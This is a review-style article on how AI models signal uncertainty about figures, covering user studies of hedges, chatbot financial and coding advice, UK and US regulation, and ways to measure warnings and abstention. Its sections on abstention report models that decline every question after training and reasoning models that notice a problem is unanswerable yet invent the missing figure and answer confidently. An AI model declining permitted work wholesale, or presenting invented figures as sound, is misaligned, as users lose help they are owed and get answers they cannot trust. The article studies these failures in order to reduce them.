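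The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no sign of doubt, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. The researchers see a risk that people treat the diagram as a substitute for checking. The results can also be read more favorably, because those who saw the diagram searched for 33.9% of the wrong answers but only 15.7% of the right ones, while the group that saw no sign of doubt showed no significant difference. People with the diagram checked less but targeted their checks better, and ended up about as accurate. That would be a real benefit if the diagram's percentages were reliable, but the researchers deliberately left them uncalibrated, as a typical product might.

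The single percentage for the whole answer did not help, but it was overconfident, and an accurate one might have helped. The three displays also differed in more than how finely they divided the answer. Shading used token probabilities, the other two used percentages stated by the model, and each display had its own graphics. The experiment is therefore better evidence about these three designs than about fine and coarse warnings in general.

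Some older research on numerical displays is more encouraging. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Bansal and colleagues found that showing an AI's confidence as a number improved people's performance at classifying text and answering questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues showed participants an AI's house valuation as a set of dots spread over the possible prices, and participants slowed down and thought more analytically. This is the closest of these results to the house-price forecast, and it supports showing a range of outcomes.

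### Helping people choose what to check

A long answer can contain many doubtful statements, and marking them all leaves the reader to decide where to start. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists doubtful points in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high.

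Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used both U-Lens and the simpler display, on different texts. They had to prepare a model-written biography, historical account or scientific explanation for a teammate, and could check only five points in each text. On average, they used 1.75 of the five checks on points that contained no error with the simpler display, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished the task faster with U-Lens, in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8, and found it less demanding.

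Participants were not significantly better at judging the points they checked, getting 72.5% right with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels. The study had so few people that a real gain of ten points could easily fail to reach significance. But directing people to an error is not enough to make sure they recognize it. Nearly all the points they checked with U-Lens contained an error, and they still misjudged more than a quarter of the points they checked.

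Six participants worried that following the list interrupted their reading or led them to neglect text that the system had not marked. Shaded words can cause the same neglect, because a warning on one number can make the others seem reliable. A model can reduce this risk by also listing the numbers it checked.

### Do people tune warnings out?

There is some evidence for the common objection that warnings annoy people and that people soon learn to ignore them. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people's stated desire to use the AI fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when half the answers had a first-person hedge. One participant found it too "non-committal" to trust. Impersonal hedges did not reduce people's desire to use the AI, but first-person hedges improved accuracy more. A company that chose between them by measuring how much people used its product would probably pick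 the wording that was worse for accuracy.

People also often disregard warnings they have noticed. They agreed with about half of the hedged wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people accept wrong answers even though every major chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes. Many participants in their group without any display said they knew AI was unreliable, but the group still agreed with about half of the wrong answers. Such notices may still help, since the same paper cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which statements about a chatbot's limitations reduced excessive trust.

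Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal, such as a computer security warning or a hospital alarm. Users seem especially likely to habituate to a notice that is identical under every reply, because they never have a reason to read it again.

The hedging experiments provide little evidence about whether people pay less attention to hedges over time, because most lasted about 20 minutes and had only eight questions. Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment was a slightly longer test. Each person saw 40 answers, all with a statement of confidence, and the statements still had a strong effect on average, though people may have paid less attention by the end. Participants also had to judge how likely each answer was to be right, so they had more reason to keep reading the statements than someone who sees ten hedges a day for a year.

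The reply to the objection is that people will keep noticing warnings that are rare, specific and usually justified. Whether a model can give such warnings depends on how often its numbers are wrong, as well as how well it can tell the wrong ones from the right ones. Suppose it attaches a warning to 80% of its wrong numbers. The table shows how many of its warnings would be justified if it gave 1,000 numbers.

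| Numbers that are wrong | Right numbers with a warning | Justified warnings | False alarms | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% | 1% | 16 | about 10 | 62% |

When a model becomes more accurate but no better at detecting its errors, most of its warnings become false alarms. A user who has to check six or seven numbers to find one error may well stop checking. The model in this example would have to cut its warnings on right answers by a factor of ten to keep its warnings credible.

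A warning that is justified only 14% of the time can still be worth following when the stakes are high. If a check costs 17 cents, it isn't worth making for a $1 mistake in a tip, where the expected saving is 14 cents, but it is for a $1,000 mistake in a pension plan, where the expected saving is $140. Warning only about numbers that matter is therefore another way to keep warnings rare, and it doesn't require a better detector.

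U-Lens is the best evidence here that specific warnings work better than vague ones. People using it made fewer unnecessary checks, and 15 of the 18 said it reduced their workload. But it was compared with labels on every sentence rather than a standing disclaimer, and each person used it for less than half an hour. The experiment on shaded words is also a reason not to assume that more specific warnings are always better. The arithmetic case for selective warnings is strong, but the evidence about how people respond to them over time is much weaker.

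### How far do quiz results carry over?

Most of these participants were paid to answer questions that had no consequences for them. Kim and colleagues paid everyone five dollars, whatever they answered. Zheng and colleagues promised a bonus of 20 pence for careful answers, but gave it to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. Some participants barely read the material. Tao and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how confident sentences sounded and told them to give refusals a score of 0, but some gave them 100. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 people for reasons such as failed attention checks, so the remaining participants may have been more careful than ordinary users.

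The effects could be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. People with money at stake have more reason to check a doubtful answer, and Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice when checking is more worthwhile. But the experiments made checking unusually easy to remember. Villavicencio and colleagues put a search panel next to each answer and asked people which sources they had used, while a borrower comparing lenders on a phone has no such reminder.

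The AI's accuracy was also artificial. When half the answers are wrong, it makes sense to be suspicious, and people may realize this after a few questions. With an assistant that is nearly always right, they would have less reason to react to a hedge, and a random hedge would do more harm than good. The direction of the main effects is more likely than their size to carry over to everyday use. It would be surprising if "I'm not sure" made a tax figure more convincing than "I'm sure", or if a long explanation stopped being persuasive when the topic was a mortgage.

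Numbers also differ from medical facts in how easily people can check them. One of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. People can check a loan payment in a spreadsheet in half a minute, so a warning about arithmetic could help more than these experiments suggest. A buyer can't check a forecast of a house's price in ten years, so a warning about it can only lead them to borrow less or keep more in reserve. Studies of financial advice are better suited than quizzes to measuring that choice.

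## What happens when people take financial and technical advice from a model?

People who ask for investment advice often know too little to judge it, so they may not notice when it is bad. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory study with 64 participants, 60 of whom were included in the analysis. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as someone who wants steady dividends from well-established companies. An AI adviser running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, interviewed participants about their preferences and then discussed four stocks with them.

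Participants then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had ranked the same stocks by how well they met the investor's three preferences. The correlation between the two rankings measures how well the adviser guided people, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

Every participant tried two advisers. Half compared an adviser that used the interview results with one that ignored them. The other half compared two advisers that both used the results, one with an extroverted personality and one with a conscientious personality. The ratings are out of 7.

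| Adviser | Correlation with expert | Trust in its competence | Willingness to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the interview | 0.11 | 5.69 | 5.31 |
| Used the interview | 0.31 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 6.08 | 5.46 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.96 | 4.89 |

People trusted the competence of the first two advisers equally, although one knew nothing about the investor. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the interview had captured most of the investor's preferences, but it was −0.23 when the interview had not, so people in that group tended to favor the wrong stocks. The adviser may not be the only cause, because some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, which could have distorted both the interview and their own ranking.

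Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, but there is only weak evidence that its guidance was worse. If everyone had ranked the four stocks at random, the averages for two advisers with 30 rankings each would differ by at least as much as they did here about a third of the time. It is safer to conclude that people preferred the extroverted adviser without getting better guidance from it.

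The conscientious adviser also used more negative and uncertain words, while the extroverted one emphasised an investment's good points and passed over serious drawbacks. Some participants found the conscientious adviser less confident. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges also made people less keen to use the AI. A company that chose its adviser by customer satisfaction could therefore easily end up with the one that warns less.

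### Advice that depends on one answer

The share of savings that a model recommends putting in stocks can be unreliable even if the model calculates it correctly. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that share depends on a single question about willingness to take risks. A US survey asked the same people this question in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers ranging from "substantial" risk to none, and 41% of them gave a different answer the second time.

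The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They described each household twice, changing only the answer about risk. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For someone with $100,000 to invest, that is a shift of $24,000 to $35,000 into or out of stocks.

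Part of the change in people's answers was probably real, because the 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews. But the models' advice changed about as much in a separate test based on a six-month retest with no crisis in between.

Bakshi and colleagues also estimated how far the advice ought to move. They treat each answer as a person's true attitude plus random noise. The share of a change in the answer that a model should believe is then

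λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and other known facts can predict. In the survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.26 / 0.79, or about 0.33. If a client's answer moves by one level, the model's estimate of their attitude should move by only a third of a level. Discounting the answer in this way would cut the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. This assumes that a model told that the answer is very reliable shows how it thinks true attitudes should affect advice.

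Asking the model the same question again would not reveal the problem. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, the recommendation moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points on average. Comparing repeated answers is a useful way to check arithmetic, but here the uncertainty comes from what the client told the model, which is the same each time.

A useful warning would show the client how much depends on their answer:

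> I suggest about 60% in stocks, but this depends heavily on your answer about risk. If you had chosen the next more cautious answer, I would have suggested about 40%. Which of those two answers is closer to how you'd feel if your savings fell by a fifth?

The question at the end may help more than the warning. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected their answer, and the models still responded to a real change when the client confirmed it. Actual clients may not correct themselves as neatly as the scripted ones did. Also, in the experiment on everyday decisions, people who had answered an assistant's questions checked its work less.

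Warning the model instead of the client had a worse side effect. When the researchers told the models that the answer was noisy, some gave steadier advice, but they also moved cautious clients towards a standard portfolio. They recommended that clients unwilling to take any risk hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found that most of the models they tested chose portfolios mainly by the client's stated risk tolerance. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently, and asked four OpenAI models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' characteristics. For most of the OpenAI models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income carried very little. The weight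 was spread more evenly for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four.

Ross and Lo argue that US rules require advice to suit a client's whole situation, including age, income and how soon they will need the money, so a recommendation that follows the client's answer to one question can't be suitable, whatever the right portfolio is. They don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. Their argument is most persuasive for GPT-4o, which relied most heavily on a few characteristics, and least persuasive for GPT-5.4. Web search only partly reduced the dependence on risk tolerance, and it made different clients' portfolios more alike in three of the four models.

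A client can't see this in the reply. The explanation may mention the client's age, income and plans to retire early even when the model based the percentage almost entirely on their answer about risk.

AI advice can still be better than none. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey) reports that it encourages people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they age, although it often adjusts poorly to shocks such as losing a job. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that when women or people with less financial knowledge wrote the prompts, the recommendations would leave the people asking with less wealth. The people least able to spot weak advice may therefore also receive more of it.

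### How often is the advice wrong?

The most widely reported accuracy test comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms and so has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots do badly. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about UK pensions, tax, debt and savings. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that each model answered every question five times, and that the 17 models still in use gave wrong or incomplete answers 57% of the time.

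| Questions or models | Wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| Easiest questions, with no calculation | 46% |
| Hard questions, with interacting tax rules and precise figures | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |

The marking was strict, and an answer failed if it lacked any required figure, rule, warning or deadline. Incomplete answers made up 55.5% of the failures. If these had not counted as failures, the failure rate would have been about 25% instead of 57%. Some omissions matter as much as errors, because a correct tax figure is little use to someone who misses a deadline the answer left out. But a borrower who hears that chatbots are "wrong 57% of the time" probably won't realise that the figure includes answers that only lacked a caveat.

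Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules made up 2.3% of the failures. These errors are especially dangerous because, as Saturn notes, the wrong answers had the same authoritative tone as the right ones. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge, and that a Claude model invented a student loan exemption for graduates who move abroad.

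Saturn's results also help in judging whether vague warnings are worthwhile. In the medical experiment, a randomly placed first-person hedge helped as much as it hurt when about 26% of answers were wrong. The error rate for financial answers is far above that level by Saturn's strict count and close to it by the more lenient count. On hard questions, where even the best model failed 67% of the time, a hedge is too weak. The model should state which rules apply, say that it can't reliably work out the result, and send the user to a qualified adviser.

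The consumer group Which? found that ChatGPT can give bad financial advice when a question contains a wrong number. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking it how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA (individual savings account) is a British account with tax-free returns, and savers could pay in at most £20,000 a year. ChatGPT missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break tax rules.

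Better arithmetic would not have helped. If a model divides £25,000 into 60% shares and 40% bonds, a calculator returns exactly £15,000 and £10,000, and the saver is still £5,000 over the limit. A high confidence score on the calculation would be accurate and misleading. The model had to check the user's number against the current rule and say what it found:

> The limit is £20,000 this tax year, not £25,000, so you'd need to keep £5,000 outside the ISA. You can pay more in when the next tax year starts on 6 April.

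There is little good evidence of how much money such errors have cost people. Randall cites a warning from Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, that most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how large the errors were or whether any client lost money.

### Programming and data analysis

Readers miss errors in technical advice too. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. They then gave 12 people answers from ChatGPT and from human programmers. The participants overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time and preferred its answers 35% of the time, mainly because the answers were thorough and well written.

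The study was small and used a now-outdated version of ChatGPT, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. Its finding about which errors people missed is more likely to still hold. Participants noticed obvious mistakes but often missed those they could have found only by running the code or reading the documentation.

Marking the doubtful parts of the code can help if the marks are in the right places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers work with code suggested by a model. They compared plain code with two kinds of highlighting. One marked the tokens the model had given the lowest probability, and the other marked those a separate model predicted a programmer would edit.

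Highlighting the likely edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they preferred it. Highlighting improbable tokens was no better than no highlighting, probably because a token can be improbable without being wrong. When a model names a variable, it has many good options, so each gets a low probability. The same happens with a correct loan payment that the model could write in several formats. Shading improbable words didn't improve accuracy in the medical experiment either.

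The same idea could work for financial figures, but a developer would need a record of which figures people had to correct. A firm whose staff review an assistant's replies before clients see them could keep such a record. The record would be more useful for training warnings than the probabilities the model gave to each digit, since it would include errors caused by wrong inputs and outdated rules as well as faulty arithmetic.

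Running a program does not always expose its faults, because one with a security hole usually works normally until someone attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

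Data analysis has similar silent errors. In a spreadsheet, the pension mistake of adding a twelfth of 7% each month would look like =FV(7%/12,384,-500,-40000), which runs without an error message and returns about $1,087,500 instead of $1,009,920. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 analysts check AI-written analyses. The analysts checked the procedure by reading the code and its explanation, and checked the data by reading tables of results. An assistant can support both kinds of check by showing the formula with a few intermediate values. In the pension example, the balance after one year with no deposits should be exactly $42,800, but the faulty formula gives about $42,892.

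### Where an error can stay hidden

Most errors in code are noticed sooner than an error in a pension figure. When a program crashes, its author knows at once that something is wrong, and tests can catch many of the errors that don't cause a crash. A saver who plans around $1,087,500 may have no reason to question that figure for decades, because actual returns will differ from the assumed 7%, which can hide the mistake.

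The delay makes the error more expensive. The wrong total is about $77,600 too high. If the saver still wants to reach it, the extra amount they must save depends on when they notice:

| Age when the saver notices | Extra saving needed |
|---|---|
| 36 | $63 a month |
| 50 | $210 a month |
| 62 | $1,124 a month |
| 67 | Too late to make up by saving |

So a decision about whether to warn should take into account the chance that something else will catch the error in time. If p is the chance that a number is wrong, d the chance that the user finds the error before it does harm, and S the size of the harm, the expected loss without a warning is

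p × (1 − d) × S

Suppose a script and a savings projection each have a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost the user $100, and checking either one takes half a minute, or 17 cents' worth of the user's time. If running the script exposes 95% of such errors, the expected loss without a check is 0.02 × 0.05 × $100, or 10 cents, which is less than the check's 17 cents. If nothing would expose an error in the projection, the expected loss is $2, so a warning is worthwhile.

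Under this rule, warnings matter most for tax limits, pension totals, loan terms and eligibility rules, where users may not discover an error until the tax authority writes to them. Graduates who relied on the invented student loan exemption would probably learn that it didn't exist only after they had missed repayments. In programming, warnings are likewise more important for security, and for calculations whose results look plausible, than for code that will obviously fail if it is wrong.

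Engineering estimates vary in how easily users can check them before relying on them. A user can easily check a model's estimate of the current through an LED on a workbench, but an estimate of how much load a beam will bear may go untested until the load is on it. A model should therefore ask, or at least consider, what the user will do with the number before deciding how prominent to make the warning.

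### What regulators ask of firms

Financial regulators mostly hold the firm responsible for what its assistant tells customers. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. According to Chen, FINRA's December 2025 oversight report says firms must supervise generative AI, formally approve it before use, and have people review what customers see. Chen presents these as new requirements, but FINRA's annual oversight reports describe existing duties and good practice and don't create rules.

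In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms, but general chatbots such as ChatGPT are largely outside its remit. A review for the FCA in July 2026 raised the question of whether to change that. In October, an FCA official said the regulator would not push for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Chen reports that the FCA instead called on AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial guidance.

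Many users may not realise that a chatbot is not a regulated adviser. A disclaimer can make that clear, but it won't show them that the ISA limit in their question is wrong. A provider that puts the same disclaimer under every financial answer could meet the FCA's request and still leave users unable to tell a sound pension figure from an invented one, because the warning is the same for both.

Firms that the FCA does regulate have firmer duties. In November 2026 it set out what it expects of companies that offer AI agents, which can act for a customer as well as answer questions. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that legal obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that firms must communicate transparently. A bank therefore can't blame its model for a wrong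 loan figure, which gives it a reason to pay for calculators, current data and specific warnings.

According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly. Such an agent can act before the customer has had time to check a number. If it is about to pay £25,000 into an ISA, it should stop and ask the customer to confirm the amount against the current limit, because a warning after the payment comes too late.

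## How can one check that a model warns when it should?

To find out whether an assistant warns people about bad figures, a developer has to record two things about each number it gives: whether the number was right, and whether the reply warned about it. The test has five steps:

1. Write questions with known answers at several levels of difficulty.
2. Ask them as a user would, without mentioning confidence or errors.
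3. Ask each question several times without tools and several times with them.
4. Mark each number as right or wrong, and note whether the reply warned about that number.
5. Compare how often the model warned about wrong numbers and about right ones.

Arithmetic questions are easy to sort by difficulty. Wu and colleagues' *To Call or Not to Call*, for example, uses products of two to seven factors, so a developer can make a question harder by adding a factor. The paper counts only an exact match as correct on these tasks. For questions about money, the developer should first decide how large an error must be to matter.

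The answer key also needs checking. Gurram audited a set of tool-use tasks and found that the stored solution contradicted the question in 360 of 945 cases. Often the program that wrote the tasks had picked one product or date for the question and a different one for the key. Working out each answer from the final wording of the question avoids this mismatch.

Test questions should sound like ordinary conversation, such as "We're borrowing $300,000 at 6% over 30 years. What will we pay each month, and how much of the first payment is interest?" The two numbers in the answer are scored separately. A line under the reply saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't count as a warning about either.

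One attempt per question is not enough, because replies vary. When Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice at the setting meant to remove randomness, about 15% of the marks differed between the runs. Repeated runs also help because a model often gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. If it warns more often on the wrong attempts, it is detecting its own mistakes, not just reacting to how hard the question looks.

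### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and warns about 250 of them.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| No warning | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that came with a warning, here 150 / 200, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that came with a warning, here 100 / 800, or 12.5%. Among the answers without a warning, 50 / 750, or 6.7%, are wrong, so a user who trusts only these answers sees a third of the overall error rate of 20%.

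The hit rate means little by itself, because a model can get a perfect one by warning about everything:

| Policy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong among unwarned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 75% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Warn about everything | 100% | 100% | there are none |
| Warn about nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Warn about 250 answers at random | 25% | 25% | 20% |

The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 62.5 points for the model and zero for the other three policies, which don't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

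Gurram's test of a small program shows why warnings should be compared with random ones. The program withheld an agent's answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld about a third of the answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered that share to 37.1%. Under stricter marking, the program did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the model had got 100 of those wrong in a separate run without the program, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 that it got wrong. Variation between the two runs explains some of that gap, but there is no good evidence here that the program could pick out wrong answers.

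Mixing easy and hard questions can also make warnings look better than they are. Suppose a model gets 20 of 500 easy questions and 180 of 500 hard ones wrong, and it warns about every hard question but no easy ones. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 40%, a difference of 50 points. Yet within each group, its warnings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The developer should therefore report the rates for each level of difficulty as well as overall.

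A test also needs enough errors to measure the hit rate precisely. With 200 wrong answers, a measured hit rate of 75% has a margin of error of about six points either way. A model that is wrong 2% of the time has to give 10,000 answers to produce that many errors. GPT-6.1 Sol made only three mistakes on Mohsenvand's 220 arithmetic problems, so its hit rate on them could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Harder questions produce errors faster, but a model may flag errors in 40-digit squares more reliably than errors in a loan payment, so a good hit rate on the squares is weak evidence that it will flag wrong loan payments.

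### How sure should the model be before it stays silent?

If the model attaches a confidence score to each answer, the developer can choose the score below which the model warns. A risk–coverage curve shows the options. For each possible cut-off, it plots the share of answers that would go out without a warning, called coverage, against the share of those that would be wrong, called risk. This coverage is unrelated to how often a range contains the true value, which is also called coverage.

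The 1,000 answers might divide up like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Coverage down to this level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 500 | 20 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 88% | 250 | 30 | 75% | 6.7% |
| 53% | 150 | 70 | 90% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 100% | 20.0% |

The second row is the earlier example, where the model warns about everything with a confidence score below 88%. If the scores carried no information, the curve would be flat, with a risk of about 20% at every level of coverage.

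The best cut-off depends on what a missed error costs. A warning is worthwhile when the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of checking. If a check takes 17 cents' worth of the user's time and a missed error costs a dollar, the model should warn whenever the chance of an error is above 17%. The table gives the total cost for all 1,000 answers, assuming that the user checks every number with a warning and corrects any mistake.

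| Warn at a confidence of | Warnings | Missed errors | Total if an error costs $1 | Total if an error costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 200 | $200 | $20,000 |
| 20% | 100 | 120 | $137 | $12,017 |
| 53% or less | 250 | 50 | $92.50 | $5,042.50 |
| 88% or less | 500 | 20 | $105 | $2,085 |
| Any level | 1,000 | 0 | $170 | $170 |

The best number of warnings is 250 for one-dollar errors. With hundred-dollar errors, the user should check all 1,000 numbers, which doesn't require warnings. Few people would do that, so it is better to make the model more accurate in that case, for instance by requiring it to use a calculator.

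Developers can train one model to answer at several confidence cut-offs. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, c points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is above c. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on five values of c at once and paired each value with an instruction, ranging from one to always attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Changing the instruction moves the model along its risk–coverage curve.

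On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model did this by declining most of the questions. It answered at most about 18% of all the questions correctly, so at least a third of the answers it did give were wrong. This is still a large improvement, but someone who wants answers only when they are at least 80% likely to be right should expect at most a fifth of them to be wrong.

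Models can also learn to warn about everything. When Arora and colleagues used a standard training method with c at 0.4, a smaller model ended up declining every question. A model that almost always declines makes too few attempts to learn from. Their remedy was to maximize

(1 − c) × ln(S) + c × ln(1 − E)

where S is the chance of a right answer to a given question and E the chance of a wrong one. As S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a model that never answers is under strong pressure to try again. A test that reported only errors would have given the collapsed model a perfect score.

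### Questions that lack a necessary number

Some questions have no right answer because the user has left something out. If a borrower asks for the payment on $300,000 over 30 years without giving a rate, the model should ask for the rate or give a figure and state the rate it assumed. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that the signal for spotting such questions differs from the signal for spotting a wrong answer. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, so a test should include both incomplete questions and complete ones that the model may get wrong, and score them separately.

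*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of questions that models shouldn't answer outright. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that are unanswerable for reasons such as missing information, false premises or outdated facts. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, without mentioning its weight. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as an abstention, including one that adds a caveat or points out what is missing.

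The 20 models abstained unreliably, and larger ones did hardly any better than small ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from, and found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and less often on one dataset.

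A likely cause is that reasoning training usually rewards only right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model family after each stage of training and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to report it.

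These models are now old, but the problem remained as of September 2026. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open reasoning models from six families. Half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench. The rest were school word problems, some with a single figure missing, which is closer to what a forgetful borrower might type. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and worse at abstaining than a group of 83 people, even though the instructions told the models that information might be missing. The ordinary versions of the same models did not have this weakness.

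When the models did answer, they tended to make up the missing figure. If a problem left out the number of students on a campus, a model might pick a number it considered common and calculate with that. The models usually noticed that something was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore added a penalty for reasoning that continued past that point. This improved abstention on unanswerable questions by roughly 15 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the others by about 3. Rewarding models only for answering correctly, or for abstaining when a question was unanswerable, also improved abstention and gave similar accuracy. The main benefit of the penalty was shorter reasoning. Reasoning models can therefore learn to abstain if their training includes questions that call for it. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested models with 4 to 32 billion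 parameters and trained only the smaller ones, so the leading commercial models may do better.

Arora and colleagues' results suggest that some of this skill carries over between subjects. They trained their model only on mathematics, but its F1 score on AbstentionBench rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as the instructions became more cautious, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary model of the same size. The F1 score combines the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate with the share of necessary abstentions it made.

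A high score on these benchmarks is limited evidence that a model will warn users about unreliable numbers. Most of the questions are unanswerable by design, so they don't test whether a model would flag a carrying mistake in a sum it could have got right. Questions edited to be unanswerable may also look different from real ones. *EARS* (2026), which proposes an abstention method for systems made up of many AI agents, makes this criticism. A firm with records of real requests could test the model on those where customers forgot to include needed information.

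### Who marks the replies?

Software can check whether a payment of $1,798.65 is right, but it is worse at deciding whether "this should be close, though rates do move" is a warning about that payment. Researchers usually use another model, called an AI judge, to decide this. AbstentionBench's judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies.

A judge that is 88% accurate can distort the results. Suppose it mislabels 12% of replies that contain a warning and 12% of those that don't. If the true hit rate is 75%, the measured rate would be 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12, or 69%. If the true rate of false alarms is 12.5%, the measured rate would be 0.125 × 0.88 + 0.875 × 0.12, or 21.5%. The false-alarm rate almost doubles because few right answers come with warnings, so most of the judge's mistakes on right answers add false alarms.

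If the judge's error rate e is known, the developer can undo the distortion by calculating

true rate = (reported rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

which turns 21.5% back into 12.5%. This works only if the judge is equally likely to miss a warning and to imagine one. A developer should check that on a few hundred replies labelled by people.

The judge's instructions matter too. Gurram compared 17 combinations of judge and instructions with human labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, and changing only the instructions changed a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. These judges were marking whether answers were correct, so the figures could differ for judges marking warnings. But anyone comparing two versions of a model should at least use the same judge and instructions for both.

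People are not always a reliable standard either. Gurram's three annotators agreed closely with each other, but they had seen only a description of each task, not the right answer. In 18 cases, their majority disagreed with a program that compared the answer with the tool's real output. The program was right in 16 of these cases, and the other two were unclear.

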